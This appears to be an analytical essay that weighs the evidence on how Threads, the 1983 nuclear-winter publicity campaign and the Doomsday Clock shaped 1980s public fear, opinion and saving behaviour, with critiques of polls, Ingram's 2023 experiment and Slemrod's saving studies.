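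The best evidence against the prediction of panic therefore comes from similar films that did reach a mass audience. The hotlines set up for *The Day After* received few calls, and accounts of *Threads* describe lost sleep but no panic. The prediction of distress was more accurate, since people found both films upsetting. This evidence doesn't show whether they also became defeatist.

### Threads and its audience

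*Threads* is set in Sheffield, where a young couple, Ruth and Jimmy, are preparing for a baby while a crisis over Iran develops on the radio and television news. Their families follow the advice in official leaflets, but it helps them little. After the attack, the story follows Ruth, and later her daughter, through thirteen years of hunger, cold and social collapse. A documentary narrator explains events.

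Mick Jackson, the director of *Threads*, worked in the BBC's science department, which management considered respectable and did not watch closely. He told the BFI that Watkins's one mistake in *The War Game* was putting his own anti-war feelings into it, which helped critics dismiss it as left-wing propaganda. Officials had also changed their approach since 1965. The Home Office gave Jackson its training notes for the people who would run Britain after an attack, partly because refusing might suggest it had something to hide. It also kept a file on the broadcasts, *BBC television programmes 'Threads' and 'On The 8th Day'*, which The National Archives lists under civil defence records for 1983 and 1984.

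BBC2 showed *Threads*, in which a fictional family starves in the cold, at 9.30 on the evening of Sunday, 23 September 1984. The following evening it showed *On the 8th Day*, a documentary from the BBC's Natural History Unit in which scientists described the predicted nuclear winter and explained why the northern hemisphere might freeze. The title refers to computer maps of world temperatures on the eighth day after a war, according to the BBC press release in The National Archives' *Nuclear war on TV*. Because the programmes were shown only a day apart, it would have been hard to separate their effects in a survey taken later that week.

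The usual figure for the audience of *Threads* is 6.9 million, which Lloyd repeats in *The end of the world as we know it*, a post on a University of Leeds history blog. That was about one in eight people in Britain, whereas *The Day After* reached at least a third of Americans. It was still a very large audience for BBC2. *The Week's Viewing in Summary* (1984), the regular bulletin of the ratings body BARB, shows that the channel had 8.6 percent of all viewing in the first week of October. The average person watched it for about two hours that week, close to the 112-minute length of *Threads*.

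An audience figure measures only how many people watched. The BBC's audience researchers also regularly asked viewers to rate programmes, and a typical report from the 1970s recorded how many people had watched to the end and how many had switched off. The share who switched off *Threads* would be useful evidence about distress, but neither Lloyd nor the BFI gives that figure or an appreciation score. Even a high score would not show that the film changed opinions, because viewers can admire a programme without changing their minds.

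### Reactions recorded in 1984

Some reactions to *Threads* were recorded at the time. BBC News' *Brutal lessons of 1984 nuclear bomb drama Threads* reports that, before the broadcast, the BBC invited about 600 local people who had worked as extras to a private viewing, and its regional news programme *Look North* interviewed some of them afterwards. Those interviews don't rely on distant memories, but the interviewees weren't typical viewers, because they had volunteered to play the victims of a nuclear attack and most of the extras supported CND.

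Neil Kinnock, the leader of the Labour Party, wrote to Jackson the next morning. He wanted the story told "time and time again", and said Jackson should not worry that horrifying films might inure people to the real thing. "The dangers of complacency are much greater than any risks of knowledge," he wrote. His letter is good evidence that the film reached a senior politician, who approved of it. But Kinnock already opposed nuclear weapons, so the letter does not show that *Threads* changed his mind.

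Accounts of the public's reaction are much vaguer. Proctor's *Splitting Atomic Minds* (2024), a history of nuclear fear and psychoanalysis in 1980s Britain, relies on an earlier author for its statement that many viewers reported insomnia and nightmares. The BBC News article *Threads*, written almost forty years after the broadcast, also mentions sleepless nights. According to the BFI, people in broadcasting came to call 23 September "the night the country didn't sleep". That cannot be literally true, since about seven people in eight did not watch. None of the three sources gives a number, so "many viewers" could mean a few hundred or a million.

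Some Britons were having nuclear nightmares before *Threads*. Proctor quotes *Greenham Women Everywhere*, a 1983 book about the women's peace movement, which includes a letter from a woman who had worked in a psychiatric hospital. One of her patients dreamed about nuclear disaster every night, felt there was nothing she could do about it, and could no longer carry on with ordinary life. One case doesn't show how common such dreams were, but it means a count of nightmares after the broadcast would be hard to interpret without one from before.

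### British opinion and the 48 percent figure

By September 1984 Britain had been arguing about nuclear weapons for almost five years. It had agreed to take 160 American cruise missiles under NATO's decision of December 1979. Protesters set up peace camps, the best known at Greenham Common in Berkshire. CND's membership had dwindled in the 1970s but, according to Proctor, grew rapidly in the early 1980s. *Threads* cannot have caused the growth that came before its broadcast. The influence may partly have run the other way, with the movement creating an audience for the film and supplying many of its extras.

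ITV, the BBC's commercial rival, had already caused a public row by scheduling another television film about nuclear war, *The Day After*, in December 1983. Learning on Screen's catalogue entry for a radio report, *Controversy over film, The Day After* (1983), lists interviews with the director, Nicholas Meyer, and with Lord Chalfont, who chaired a defence committee in the House of Lords. The entry's keywords include Michael Heseltine, then defence secretary, which suggests that the government joined the argument but doesn't show its position. Anyone studying *Threads* nine months later would have found few viewers unaffected by the earlier film or the row over it. Many people already knew what such a film would contain, so a ceiling effect would have been likely on questions about how terrible a nuclear war would be.

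A study of attitudes would also have had to separate three British questions: whether a nuclear war was likely, whether Britain should accept American cruise missiles, and whether Britain should disarm unilaterally, giving up its own nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union gave up any. A voter could fear war and reject the cruise missiles, yet want to keep the British deterrent. Unilateralism also went further than the bilateral freeze that Americans were debating, so support for one is a poor guide to support for the other.

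The British poll result most often linked to *Threads* comes from a Gallup poll that, according to Lloyd, was published in January 1985 and found that 48 percent of British teenagers believed nuclear war was likely and that they were unlikely to survive it. She gives no reference for the poll, nor its sample size, wording or interview dates. Her post is student work and gets the film's ending wrong, naming Ruth as the woman who gives birth in the last scene when it is Ruth's daughter. The figure may well be genuine, but it deserves little weight without the original Gallup tables.

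Even if Gallup did publish the figure, it would be hard to interpret. Lloyd reports that 48 percent agreed with two claims together, one about the likelihood of war and one about surviving it. The share who thought war likely could have been higher, since some teenagers may have expected a war but thought they would survive it. "Likely" also needs a time frame, because war within ten years and war within a lifetime are different predictions.

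The poll also could not show what effect *Threads* had. It came out about four months after the broadcast, and Lloyd gives neither an earlier figure nor separate results for viewers and non-viewers. She treats the 48 percent as a sign of the "nuclear anxiety" that a former schoolboy described feeling after seeing *Threads*, but teenagers may already have been just as pessimistic in the summer before the broadcast.

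Drezner (2026), in *The brutal, powerful legacy of Threads*, judges that *Threads* had less influence on public opinion and policy at the time than its American counterpart, *The Day After*. That seems plausible given its smaller audience, but the films' effects on opinion are hard to compare because the American studies found almost no change in policy views and there are no equivalent studies of *Threads*.

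### Memories collected decades later

Teachers across Britain recorded *Threads* and showed it to their classes, and many of the most vivid accounts come from former pupils. KQED's *How One Apocalyptic BBC Movie Scarred a Generation of U.K. Schoolchildren* collected some of these accounts in 2019. Chris West saw the film at thirteen, in what he believes was a religious studies lesson, and had night terrors for years. Even in the daytime, the sound of a siren would make him freeze. Will Jones, who saw it in an English class about five years after the broadcast, had recurring nightmares for a decade. He remembers hoping that such a war would never happen but believing that it would.

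Memories like these can reveal nightmares that lasted ten years, which most surveys of *The Day After* could not detect because they followed viewers for only a few days or weeks. Pupils who saw *Threads* in class had not chosen to watch it, so self-selection cannot explain their reactions. West and Jones therefore provide reasonable evidence that *Threads* could cause lasting distress in some children, and that schools showed it to children with little preparation.

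These recollections are much weaker evidence of how common such reactions were. People who were bored by the film or soon forgot it rarely contact a journalist about it 35 years later. *Those remaking Threads mustn't soften the horror*, a Spectator article by a writer who watched the broadcast at the age of eleven, calls watching it an "epochal decision" for many viewers, but people with strong memories of the film are also the most likely to write about it. Repetition also makes the testimony look more plentiful than it is. Lloyd's example of a frightened schoolchild is West again, quoted in the same words that KQED printed.

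People looking back also mix causes that survey researchers would try to separate. A thirteen-year-old in 1984 could have seen the government's advice on surviving an attack, heard about Greenham Common on the news and listened to parents argue about the missiles. Decades later, that person may attribute the fear from all of these to *Threads*, particularly now that the film has a reputation for traumatising people. Jones's recollection that he expected a war is especially uncertain, because he knows that none came, and people often misremember what they predicted.

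Jackson's own memories have a different limitation, because he was exposed to the subject for far longer than viewers who watched for two hours on a Sunday evening. He spent months of production studying and staging the destruction of a city, and he told the BFI that for many months after he finished, the film's world would sometimes flash into his mind as if he were there. His account and those of the former pupils are also almost entirely about fear. West and Jones do not mention what they wanted Britain to do about its nuclear weapons, then or later, so their nightmares cannot show whether *Threads* persuaded anyone to support disarmament.

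## The nuclear winter publicity campaign

In October 1983, three weeks before *The Day After*, Carl Sagan and four colleagues announced their prediction of nuclear winter in the United States, with help from a public-relations firm. They claimed that a nuclear war could starve people in countries that no missile had hit. BBC viewers heard scientists explain the prediction less than a year later, on the evening after *Threads*. Unlike the makers of *The Day After*, Sagan and his colleagues also asked the public to do something about the danger. Researchers surveyed the film's audience many times but apparently never surveyed the campaign's, so its effect on opinion is mostly unknown.

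### How burning cities could cool the planet

The idea began with Mars, where a dust storm covered the whole planet when the Mariner 9 probe arrived in 1971. The probe's instruments showed that the dusty upper air was warmer than usual and the ground much colder. Powell describes how Sagan, who worked on the mission, began working with James Pollack and Brian Toon to study whether volcanic dust could cool the Earth in the same way. In 1982 two other scientists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, drew attention to smoke, calculating that the fires after a nuclear war would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99 percent.

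Sagan, Pollack and Toon then worked with Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman on a fuller prediction, known as TTAPS after their initials. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) outlines the mechanism. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and the fires send up smoke full of black soot. The soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which keeps the smoke aloft. Soot that gets above the weather can stay there for years. Less light reaches the ground, so the surface cools. Crops fail in the cold and dark, and people far from any target go hungry.

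Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile magazine article from 1985, gives the calculation the team used for the amount of smoke:

smoke = area set alight × burnable material per unit of area × share that burns × share of that released as smoke

Errors in these factors also multiply. If each of the four were half what the team assumed, a war would produce one-sixteenth as much smoke.

In the team's main scenario, a war with 10,400 explosions totaling 5,000 megatons produced 225 million tons of smoke. Temperatures in the northern hemisphere fell to −23°C after three weeks and stayed below freezing for about three months. A much smaller war, with 100 megatons exploded over cities, still caused two months of freezing. The total yield mattered less than how many cities burned, although the team also assumed more burnable material in the smaller war. The smaller scenario was the most alarming part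 of the prediction because it meant that even a limited war could be a global disaster.

The model was crude. It included only one dimension, altitude, assumed that smoke immediately spread evenly over the hemisphere, and left out the heat stored in the oceans. The scientists acknowledged some of its limits, including its poor predictions for small areas and short periods.

### From the public-relations firm to the letters

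Sagan's team discussed the results with other scientists at a review meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983. That month the organisers of an autumn conference hired the firm Porter Novelli, whose campaign eventually cost $100,000, according to Reason. The firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to paint the darkened Earth and helped set up a satellite link with Moscow. Its chairman, Jack Porter, later said that the American invasion of Grenada, just before the launch, had been useful. The military restricted coverage of the invasion, so reporters ran out of news there and came home looking for another story.

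The public first read about nuclear winter on Sunday, 30 October, in *Parade*, a magazine that came inside newspapers. Sagan's three-page article had pictures of clouds spreading to cover the globe. He warned readers that he found some of the material horrifying, and urged them not to put it out of their minds. He told them that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* says that more than 10 million Americans received *Parade*, while Powell gives it 80 million readers. The first figure may count copies and the second people, but neither measures how many people read the article.

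A box headed "Something you can do" asked readers to write one letter to Reagan and one to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, which *Parade* promised to deliver. Almost anyone can write a letter, but the article gave readers little reason to think that letters would work, and Powell points out that this was a small remedy for a threat to the whole species. The number of letters would be the best measure of what readers did, but neither Powell nor Smithsonian magazine gives it.

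The next day, 500 people, including scientists, officials, military figures and religious leaders, gathered at a Washington hotel for the conference. A hundred media representatives covered it. Sagan presented the climate results, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich described the effects on living things, from a paper he had written with 19 other scientists. American and Soviet scientists compared their findings for ninety minutes over a satellite connection that the organisers called the Moscow Link. An Indonesian member of parliament told Sagan that all his country could do was pray and prepare for the worst. Sagan replied that it could do a lot more than pray, but he suggested nothing specific.

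On 20 November, Sagan told viewers of *Viewpoint*, the discussion after *The Day After*, that a real war would be worse than the one in the film. In *Foreign Affairs*, a journal for foreign policy makers and scholars, he argued that a first strike had become much less rational, since its climatic effects would reach the country that launched it. He wanted to cut the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons. The scientific paper, published in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article, stated that human extinction could not be excluded. In September 1984 Sagan published a second *Parade* article, "We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter". Despite the title, all of its recommendations were for governments and the military, and it did not suggest anything ordinary readers could do, such as writing a letter.

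### What the polls recorded

There is no known before-and-after survey of *Parade*'s readers, and no known 1980s poll that asked people whether they had heard of nuclear winter or believed in it. One may exist in an archive. Powell searched the Roper Center's large collection of American polls for questions that combined "nuclear war" with words such as "likely" and "worry", but did not search for nuclear winter by name.

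Polls about the likelihood of war are a poor substitute, because the warnings of nuclear winter, like *The Day After*, were about how bad a war would be. Sagan hoped that leaders who understood nuclear winter would be less inclined to start a war, so a reader who believed his *Parade* article could sensibly have concluded that war had become less likely. The decline in Americans' expectation of war after 1982 therefore doesn't show that the campaign failed.

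Questions about severity would be a better test, but they probably had the same ceiling effect as in the film studies. *Public mood*, a 1984 *Foreign Affairs* article on opinion surveys, reported that Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. People had more room to change their minds about what would happen to countries outside the war, but pollsters do not seem to have asked about that.

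One later poll did find rising concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported that a survey of 1,017 adults in early January 1985 found the public paying more attention to the threat of nuclear war as its worries about unemployment and the economy eased. The easing of economic worries could explain the change even if the nuclear winter publicity had no effect.

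The prediction did reach some people. Students at a Denver school had been reading about nuclear winter, so they complained that *The Day After* made nuclear war look too survivable. Several newspapers also ran a story comparing the film with the scientists' prediction. So within a month of the *Parade* article, many Americans had heard about nuclear winter in connection with the film. Researchers who studied high-school seniors mentioned nuclear winter as one possible reason for the students' growing concern about war, but did not test this explanation.

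The evidence on support for arms control is no better. No known poll from the 1980s compared the policy views of people who had and had not heard of nuclear winter. Even people who accepted the prediction could disagree about what to do. *Reason* argued that anyone who took nuclear winter seriously should favour modernised weapons aimed at military targets, because burning cities would make most of the smoke. It argued that they should also want more shelters, food reserves and the Strategic Defense Initiative. Sagan thought the same prediction called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

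### The dispute over credibility

Critics objected to publicizing the findings before a journal had published them. *Reason* called a paid campaign at that stage very unusual and compared it to stock-market manipulation. The objection had some merit, because for nearly eight weeks the public knew the conclusion while most scientists could not read the full paper. But the campaign did not replace scientific review. Other scientists had discussed the work in April, and *Smithsonian* magazine's account suggests that *Science* had already accepted the paper when Sagan decided to take the findings to *Parade*.

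Some critics attacked Sagan personally. He had not contributed much of the research, but he was famous, and the public tended to associate nuclear winter with him alone. William F. Buckley mocked him as arrogant. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and a supporter of the Strategic Defense Initiative, called him a "propagandizer". Ross notes, however, that Teller did not directly deny that a war could cool the climate, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know.

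Some of the technical objections were strong. A patchy cloud would let through more light than an even one, rain would wash out some of the smoke, and heat from the oceans would warm the land. Some weapons-effects experts thought the team had overestimated the smoke tenfold.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*. According to the historian Paul Edwards, whom Powell quotes, they expected something closer to a "nuclear fall", or autumn, with effects that varied considerably from place to place. Crops might still fail on a large scale, particularly after a war in spring, but the cold would probably not kill everyone. This weakened the case for extinction much more than the case for famine, since crops can fail without months of frost.

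Defenders of nuclear winter rely on the same distinction. Ross, who sides with the civilian scientists, writes that large follow-up studies moderated the most extreme freezing predictions but still found that a superpower war would cause catastrophic cooling across the planet. He also argues that the weapons laboratories, where the fiercest critics worked, stood to gain from the arms build-up. This is a good reason to check the critics' calculations, but it doesn't show that the critics were wrong. Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral.

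According to Ross's summary, researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole Earth substantially. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would get that high. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every stage from the detonations to the effects on society.

No polls from before and after October 1983 that asked about trust in Sagan, or in scientists who warned of nuclear war, have turned up, so there is no measurement of whether the dispute reduced public trust. The backlash against Sagan that Smithsonian magazine describes came from conservatives, fellow scientists and a think-tank that supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, rather than the general public. The historian Edwards thought that nuclear winter already had a permanent place in the popular imagination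 by 1986, though this is a judgement and not a poll result. If Edwards was right, the lower estimates came too late to dislodge it.

Evidence about elites is a little better, though it consists of letters, columns and testimony. Sagan clearly lost standing with some colleagues and made enemies among supporters of Reagan's defence policy, many of whom would have opposed him anyway. Official interest in the question continued, since American and international agencies paid for the follow-up studies.

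### Ingram's experiment, forty years later

The most direct evidence that information about nuclear winter can change a policy opinion comes from Ingram (2023), *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*. Ingram, who worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), surveyed 3,000 people online on 25 January 2023, half in Britain and half in the United States.

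In each country, 750 people answered questions about what they knew of nuclear winter and how many people they thought would die in a major war from blast, radiation and starvation. They then spent one minute looking at two infographics based on a 2022 study, which estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. Ingram told them that the scale of the effect was controversial. The other 750 people in each country, the control group, did none of this.

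Everyone then read two invented news reports from July 2023. In the first, Ukraine fired 40 missiles deep into Russia, and experts debated how NATO should respond if Russia used nuclear weapons. In the second, Russia exploded three weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants rated their support for five responses, from a nuclear strike on Russia to a ceasefire ultimatum.

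| Support for a nuclear strike | Control group | Saw the infographics | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 points |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 points |
| Both countries | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) | 3.3 points |

CSER's *Opinion Poll Survey* (2023), a summary for the public, described the results as falls of 16 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Britain. Those are relative falls, measured against the support in the control group. In absolute terms, the infographics changed the answers of about three people in every hundred. (The counts in the table actually give relative falls of 17 and 14 percent, and groups of slightly unequal size would explain the difference.)

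Ingram describes his findings as statistically significant at the 95 percent level, but by these counts, neither country's result reaches that level. Each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true effect in either country alone could plausibly be zero. Combining the two countries gives a difference of 3.3 points with a standard error of 1.4. If the infographics had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in forty. I take this as reasonable evidence of a small effect.

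Support for a nuclear strike fell most among supporters of the parties in power. Among Democrats, it was 24.6 percent in the control group and 15.8 percent in the group that saw the infographics. Among British Conservatives, it was 33.3 percent and 22.3 percent. The Democrats account for the entire American result. Thirty fewer of them supported a strike, compared with 27 fewer Americans overall, so support among other Americans was, if anything, slightly higher with the infographics. It isn't obvious why a warning about famine would persuade only Democrats, and differences between subgroups are often due to chance.

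Ingram was the report's only author, and ScienceAlert notes that it was not peer reviewed. He recruited participants through an internet polling company. They answered minutes after seeing the infographics, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted until the next day. Unlike the control group, the informed group had also just estimated how many people would die in a nuclear war, so some of the effect may come from thinking about mass death in general and not from learning about nuclear winter. On the other hand, everyone read a warning that a nuclear strike risked a wider nuclear war. About four in five people in the control group did not support a strike, so the infographics had limited room to reduce support further.

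The experiment also provides weak evidence that the 1980s campaign had a lasting effect. Of the participants whom Ingram asked, 9.1 percent of Americans and 5.4 percent of Britons reported a good understanding of nuclear winter from the debates of that decade. Fewer said the same of recent media coverage (7.5 and 3.2 percent) or recent academic studies (5.2 and 1.6 percent). Participants rated their own knowledge, and some were too young to remember 1983. Those who remembered it may have learned about nuclear winter from *Threads* instead of from Sagan.

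No later experiment appears to have repeated Ingram's test. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles on the subject published since the Cold War, but judged that most of the research was still scattered, one-off studies. Several experiments have tested related messages. The War Prevention Initiative summarises two by Koch and Wells, in which vivid information about a nuclear strike's consequences made people less likely to support one.

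In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), the political scientist Scott Sagan and his coauthor Valentino tested how Americans respond to conflicting messages about using nuclear weapons. Their design is closer than Ingram's to what happened in the 1980s, when people who read about nuclear winter could also hear Teller or Buckley dismiss it. Ingram's participants read only a brief note that the science was disputed, so the effect he measured might have been smaller if they had heard a critic argue against nuclear winter.

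Enormous death tolls may fail to persuade because of psychic numbing, a loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. In the fourteen surveys of *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), Americans chose between continuing a ground war against Iran and launching a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. The researchers conclude that psychic numbing is one of several biases that increase support for nuclear strikes. People opposed to nuclear weapons also became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. Warnings about nuclear winter might numb people less than warnings about foreign casualties, because the famine would also reach the country that launched the strike, but none of these experiments compared the two.

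## The Doomsday Clock as a warning and as a measure of fear

*The Day After* and the nuclear winter campaign were mainly about how bad a nuclear war would be, while the Doomsday Clock is about how close the world is to one. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the Clock's hands four times between 1980 and 1988, and a newspaper could report each move in a sentence. The economist Joel Slemrod also used the minutes to midnight as a record of how threatened Americans had felt since the 1940s, because there were few other candidates.

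### Who sets the Clock

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Clock for the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1947. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because the position "suited my eye", according to the *Bulletin*. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor, first moved the hands in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He consulted colleagues but made every change himself until he died in 1973, when the magazine's board of directors took over. Forty-seven scientists, 18 of them Nobel prizewinners, advised the *Bulletin* on the 1984 move, according to Time's *Scientists move up doomsday*.

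A Science and Security Board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies now sets the Clock every year. It consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

The table lists the Doomsday Clock's moves in the 1980s and its most recent move. The 1980s settings match those in International Business Times' *Doomsday Clock 2018*. The reasons come from the *Bulletin*'s timeline, which mixes original wording with later summaries.

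| Announced | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | From nine to seven | Stalled arms talks, crises over resources, and growing "irrationality" in how states behaved |
| 1981 | From seven to four | The invasion of Afghanistan and a harder American nuclear posture |
| January 1984 | From four to three | An almost complete breakdown of communication between the superpowers, and a faster arms race |
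| January 1988 | From three to six | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |
| 27 January 2026 | From 89 seconds to 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers and collapsing international cooperation |

The 2026 setting is the closest to midnight so far, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' website still shows it beside the *November 2026* (2026) issue. When the Clock stood at 100 seconds, The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* counted 24 moves since 1947, sixteen forward and eight back. All three moves since then have been forward.

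### What a setting means

A Doomsday Clock setting, such as three minutes to midnight, is a group's judgement and cannot be converted into a probability of war. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* places the Clock somewhere between an art project and a scientific measurement. It calls the first setting somewhat arbitrary, and every later setting is a step forward or back from it.

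The steps have no fixed size either. In 1991, after the Cold War ended, the directors moved the hands to 17 minutes to midnight, outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn. As of 1984 the smallest move had been one minute, but in 2025 the board moved the Clock by one second and said that even this should count as a sign of extreme danger.

Since 2007 the *Bulletin* has taken account of climate change and other dangers as well as nuclear war. The 2026 statement covers warheads, heat deaths, artificial intelligence and "mirror life", a kind of synthetic bacterium that might evade natural controls on its growth. So a setting of 85 seconds, compared with three minutes in 1984, doesn't necessarily mean the board thinks nuclear war is more than twice as likely as the 1984 board did.

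The people who set the Clock also mean it to have an effect. In 1984 the editors wrote that they had moved the hands in response to dangerous trends "and as a warning of where they lead", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Los Angeles Times (1996) described a meeting at which the directors argued over the setting before agreeing to move the hands three minutes forward, hoping to send a message to a complacent government and a weary public. This is reasonable for campaigners, but it makes the Clock less reliable as a measure of public fear, because the directors may move the hands forward precisely when the public has stopped worrying.

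### Whether an announcement changed public concern

The evidence from the 1980s is only correlational, and it is mixed. The *Bulletin* moved the Clock forward in 1981, and Americans' sense that war was imminent peaked in 1982, which would be consistent with the Clock raising fear. But that sense was already declining by the time the Clock moved forward again in 1984, and it was lower still at the end of the decade, after the Clock moved back in 1988.

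Even a perfect match between the clock and public fear would prove little, because the board that sets the clock reacts to the same news as everyone else. Its January 1984 announcement came about six weeks after the Soviets walked out of the Geneva missile talks, and its 1988 announcement came just after Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty.

The evidence that people knew about the Clock is better. The Clash referred to it in a 1980 song, although they put the time at 11.55 when the real Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight. The Who got the setting right in 1982 ("Four minutes to midnight"), and Iron Maiden's "Two Minutes to Midnight" reached number 11 in the British singles chart in 1984. The image had plainly entered popular culture, but a song can make a symbol familiar without making listeners more worried about war.

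The *Bulletin*'s leaders have sometimes claimed only that the Clock gets people talking. In Nextgov's *Shrugging Toward Doomsday* (2018), Rachel Bronson, then the organisation's head, said it was easier to follow and have opinions about the Kardashians than nuclear policy, and that the Clock gave people a way into the subject. A survey could test this claim about salience by asking people what they had talked about that week. Another speaker at the same event told the public to "demand action". The 2026 statement also ends by telling citizens to insist that leaders act, but, like Sagan's second *Parade* article, it proposes nothing specific for ordinary people to do.

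A proper test would need polls that asked identically worded questions in the days just before and just after an announcement. The questions should cover how likely people thought war was, how much they worried about it and how often they thought about it, because an announcement could change one of these without changing the others. The polls should also ask whether people had heard the news about the Clock, but only at the end, so that this question did not influence the other answers. A count of that week's news stories would show how much coverage the Clock got and what else might have frightened people.

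The polls would need large samples. If about half the public gave the worried answer, the difference between two polls of 1,000 people each would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the researcher could easily miss a real change of 3 or 4 points. Detecting a 3-point change reliably would take more than 4,000 people in each poll.

Researchers could run this test more easily now than in the 1980s. The board announces a setting every January, so pollsters can plan ahead. In some years, such as 2024, it leaves the hands where they are, and comparing those years with years when the hands moved would help separate the effect of a new setting from the effect of the publicity. Researchers could also run an experiment, randomly assigning people to read that the Clock had moved forward, that it had not moved, or nothing about it. The experiment would measure how the message affects its readers,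 and the polls would show whether enough people noticed it to change national opinion.

Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later?*, came close to the polling half of this design, although they did not study the Clock. They tracked perceptions of the risk of nuclear war during the first six months of the war in Ukraine and compared them with the amount and emotional tone of Italian news coverage. They describe the perceptions as mirroring shifts in the coverage. This is consistent with news reports affecting fear, but it doesn't show how much the coverage added, because alarming events produce both fear and alarming coverage. A Clock announcement has the advantage that its date is fixed in advance, regardless of that day's events.

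### Why people who fear a war might save less

Economists became interested in nuclear fear because it might affect saving. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, reasoned that people save to spend later, so those who think a nuclear war may prevent that have less reason to save.

A made-up case shows how strong this effect could be. A woman puts aside $100 for ten years at a real return of 3 percent a year, which gives her $134 at the end. She thinks there is an even chance of a nuclear war in that time, and that if it comes she will be dead or her savings will be worthless. On average she can then expect:

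0.5 × $134 = $67

She would need a return of about 7 percent a year just to expect her $100 back. If she lowered her estimate of the chance of war to 20 percent, she could expect about $108, and saving would look sensible again.

The argument depends on what a saver thinks war would do to her. If she expected to survive and still have access to her money, she might save more to live on afterwards. Most Americans rated their own chances of surviving as poor, so Slemrod's assumption probably held for them. The argument also assumes that she acts on a danger that, as Fiske found, most people seldom thought about. Someone may tell a pollster that war is fairly likely and still never consider it when paying into a pension.

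Slemrod tested the idea on the American economy since the Second World War. Economists already had standard equations that predicted saving from causes such as income, and he added a measure of the perceived threat of nuclear war. In outline:

saving = the effect of the usual causes + d × perceived threat + error

He tried several measures of the threat, including the Clock. If fear reduces saving, d should be negative for measures that rise with the danger. When the measure is minutes to midnight, d should be positive, because more minutes mean less danger.

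The Clock was a convenient choice because it went back to 1947, but it measured the views of an editor or a board, not those of the public. It also did not always follow events closely. The hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, through the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then moved back to twelve after the superpowers signed a test-ban treaty. A researcher who relied on the Clock would therefore treat October 1962 as no more frightening than October 1961.

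By the time Slemrod's paper appeared, the Clock had moved only eleven times in 39 years. It stayed at the same setting from 1974 until the end of 1979, regardless of changes in inflation, interest rates or the price of oil. With so few movements, other causes can easily create a misleading correlation between the Clock and saving. For example, international tension tends to bring higher military spending, which can affect taxes and interest rates, and people may change how much they save in response to those rather than to fear of war. Surveys measure households' beliefs more directly, but national saving figures still combine people who feared war with people who did not.

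The same weakness affects newer research that compares the Clock with national trends. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* describes a study that linked the Clock's advance to worsening mental and physical health. The hands have moved mostly forward for thirty years, so almost anything that has steadily worsened over the same period will correlate with the Clock.

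### The surveys of 1990

A better way to test the idea is to ask individuals about both their fears and their savings. Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett did this in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Fear of war had fallen by then. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war within ten years fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989.

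People who said they were more afraid that nuclear war was likely were less likely to save and more likely to spend more than their income. They also tended to report less favourable changes in their saving and to plan to save less relative to what they were already saving. All three relationships were statistically significant and remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences between respondents.

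This is stronger evidence than a correlation between saving and the Clock. Everyone interviewed in the same month faced the same interest rates and read much the same news, so neither can explain why the more fearful people saved less. The controls also deal with the most obvious alternative, that poorer people are both more worried and less able to save. Russett and Slemrod add that their results broadly agree with other evidence on fear and total saving, over time and between countries.

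The surveys still cannot prove that fear caused people to save less. People who live for the present by temperament may both save little and readily agree that the future looks bleak. People with no savings might also use the thought of war as an excuse. The psychological controls would remove some of this, but only as far as the survey questions captured the relevant traits. Iraq also invaded Kuwait in August 1990, between the two rounds of interviews, so some people asked about war in October may have been thinking of a war in the Gulf and its effects on oil prices and jobs.

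A panel study would be more convincing, because it could show whether the same people who became less afraid later saved more. An experiment that changed some people's expectations of war at random and then tracked their bank balances would be better still, but few people would agree to take part.

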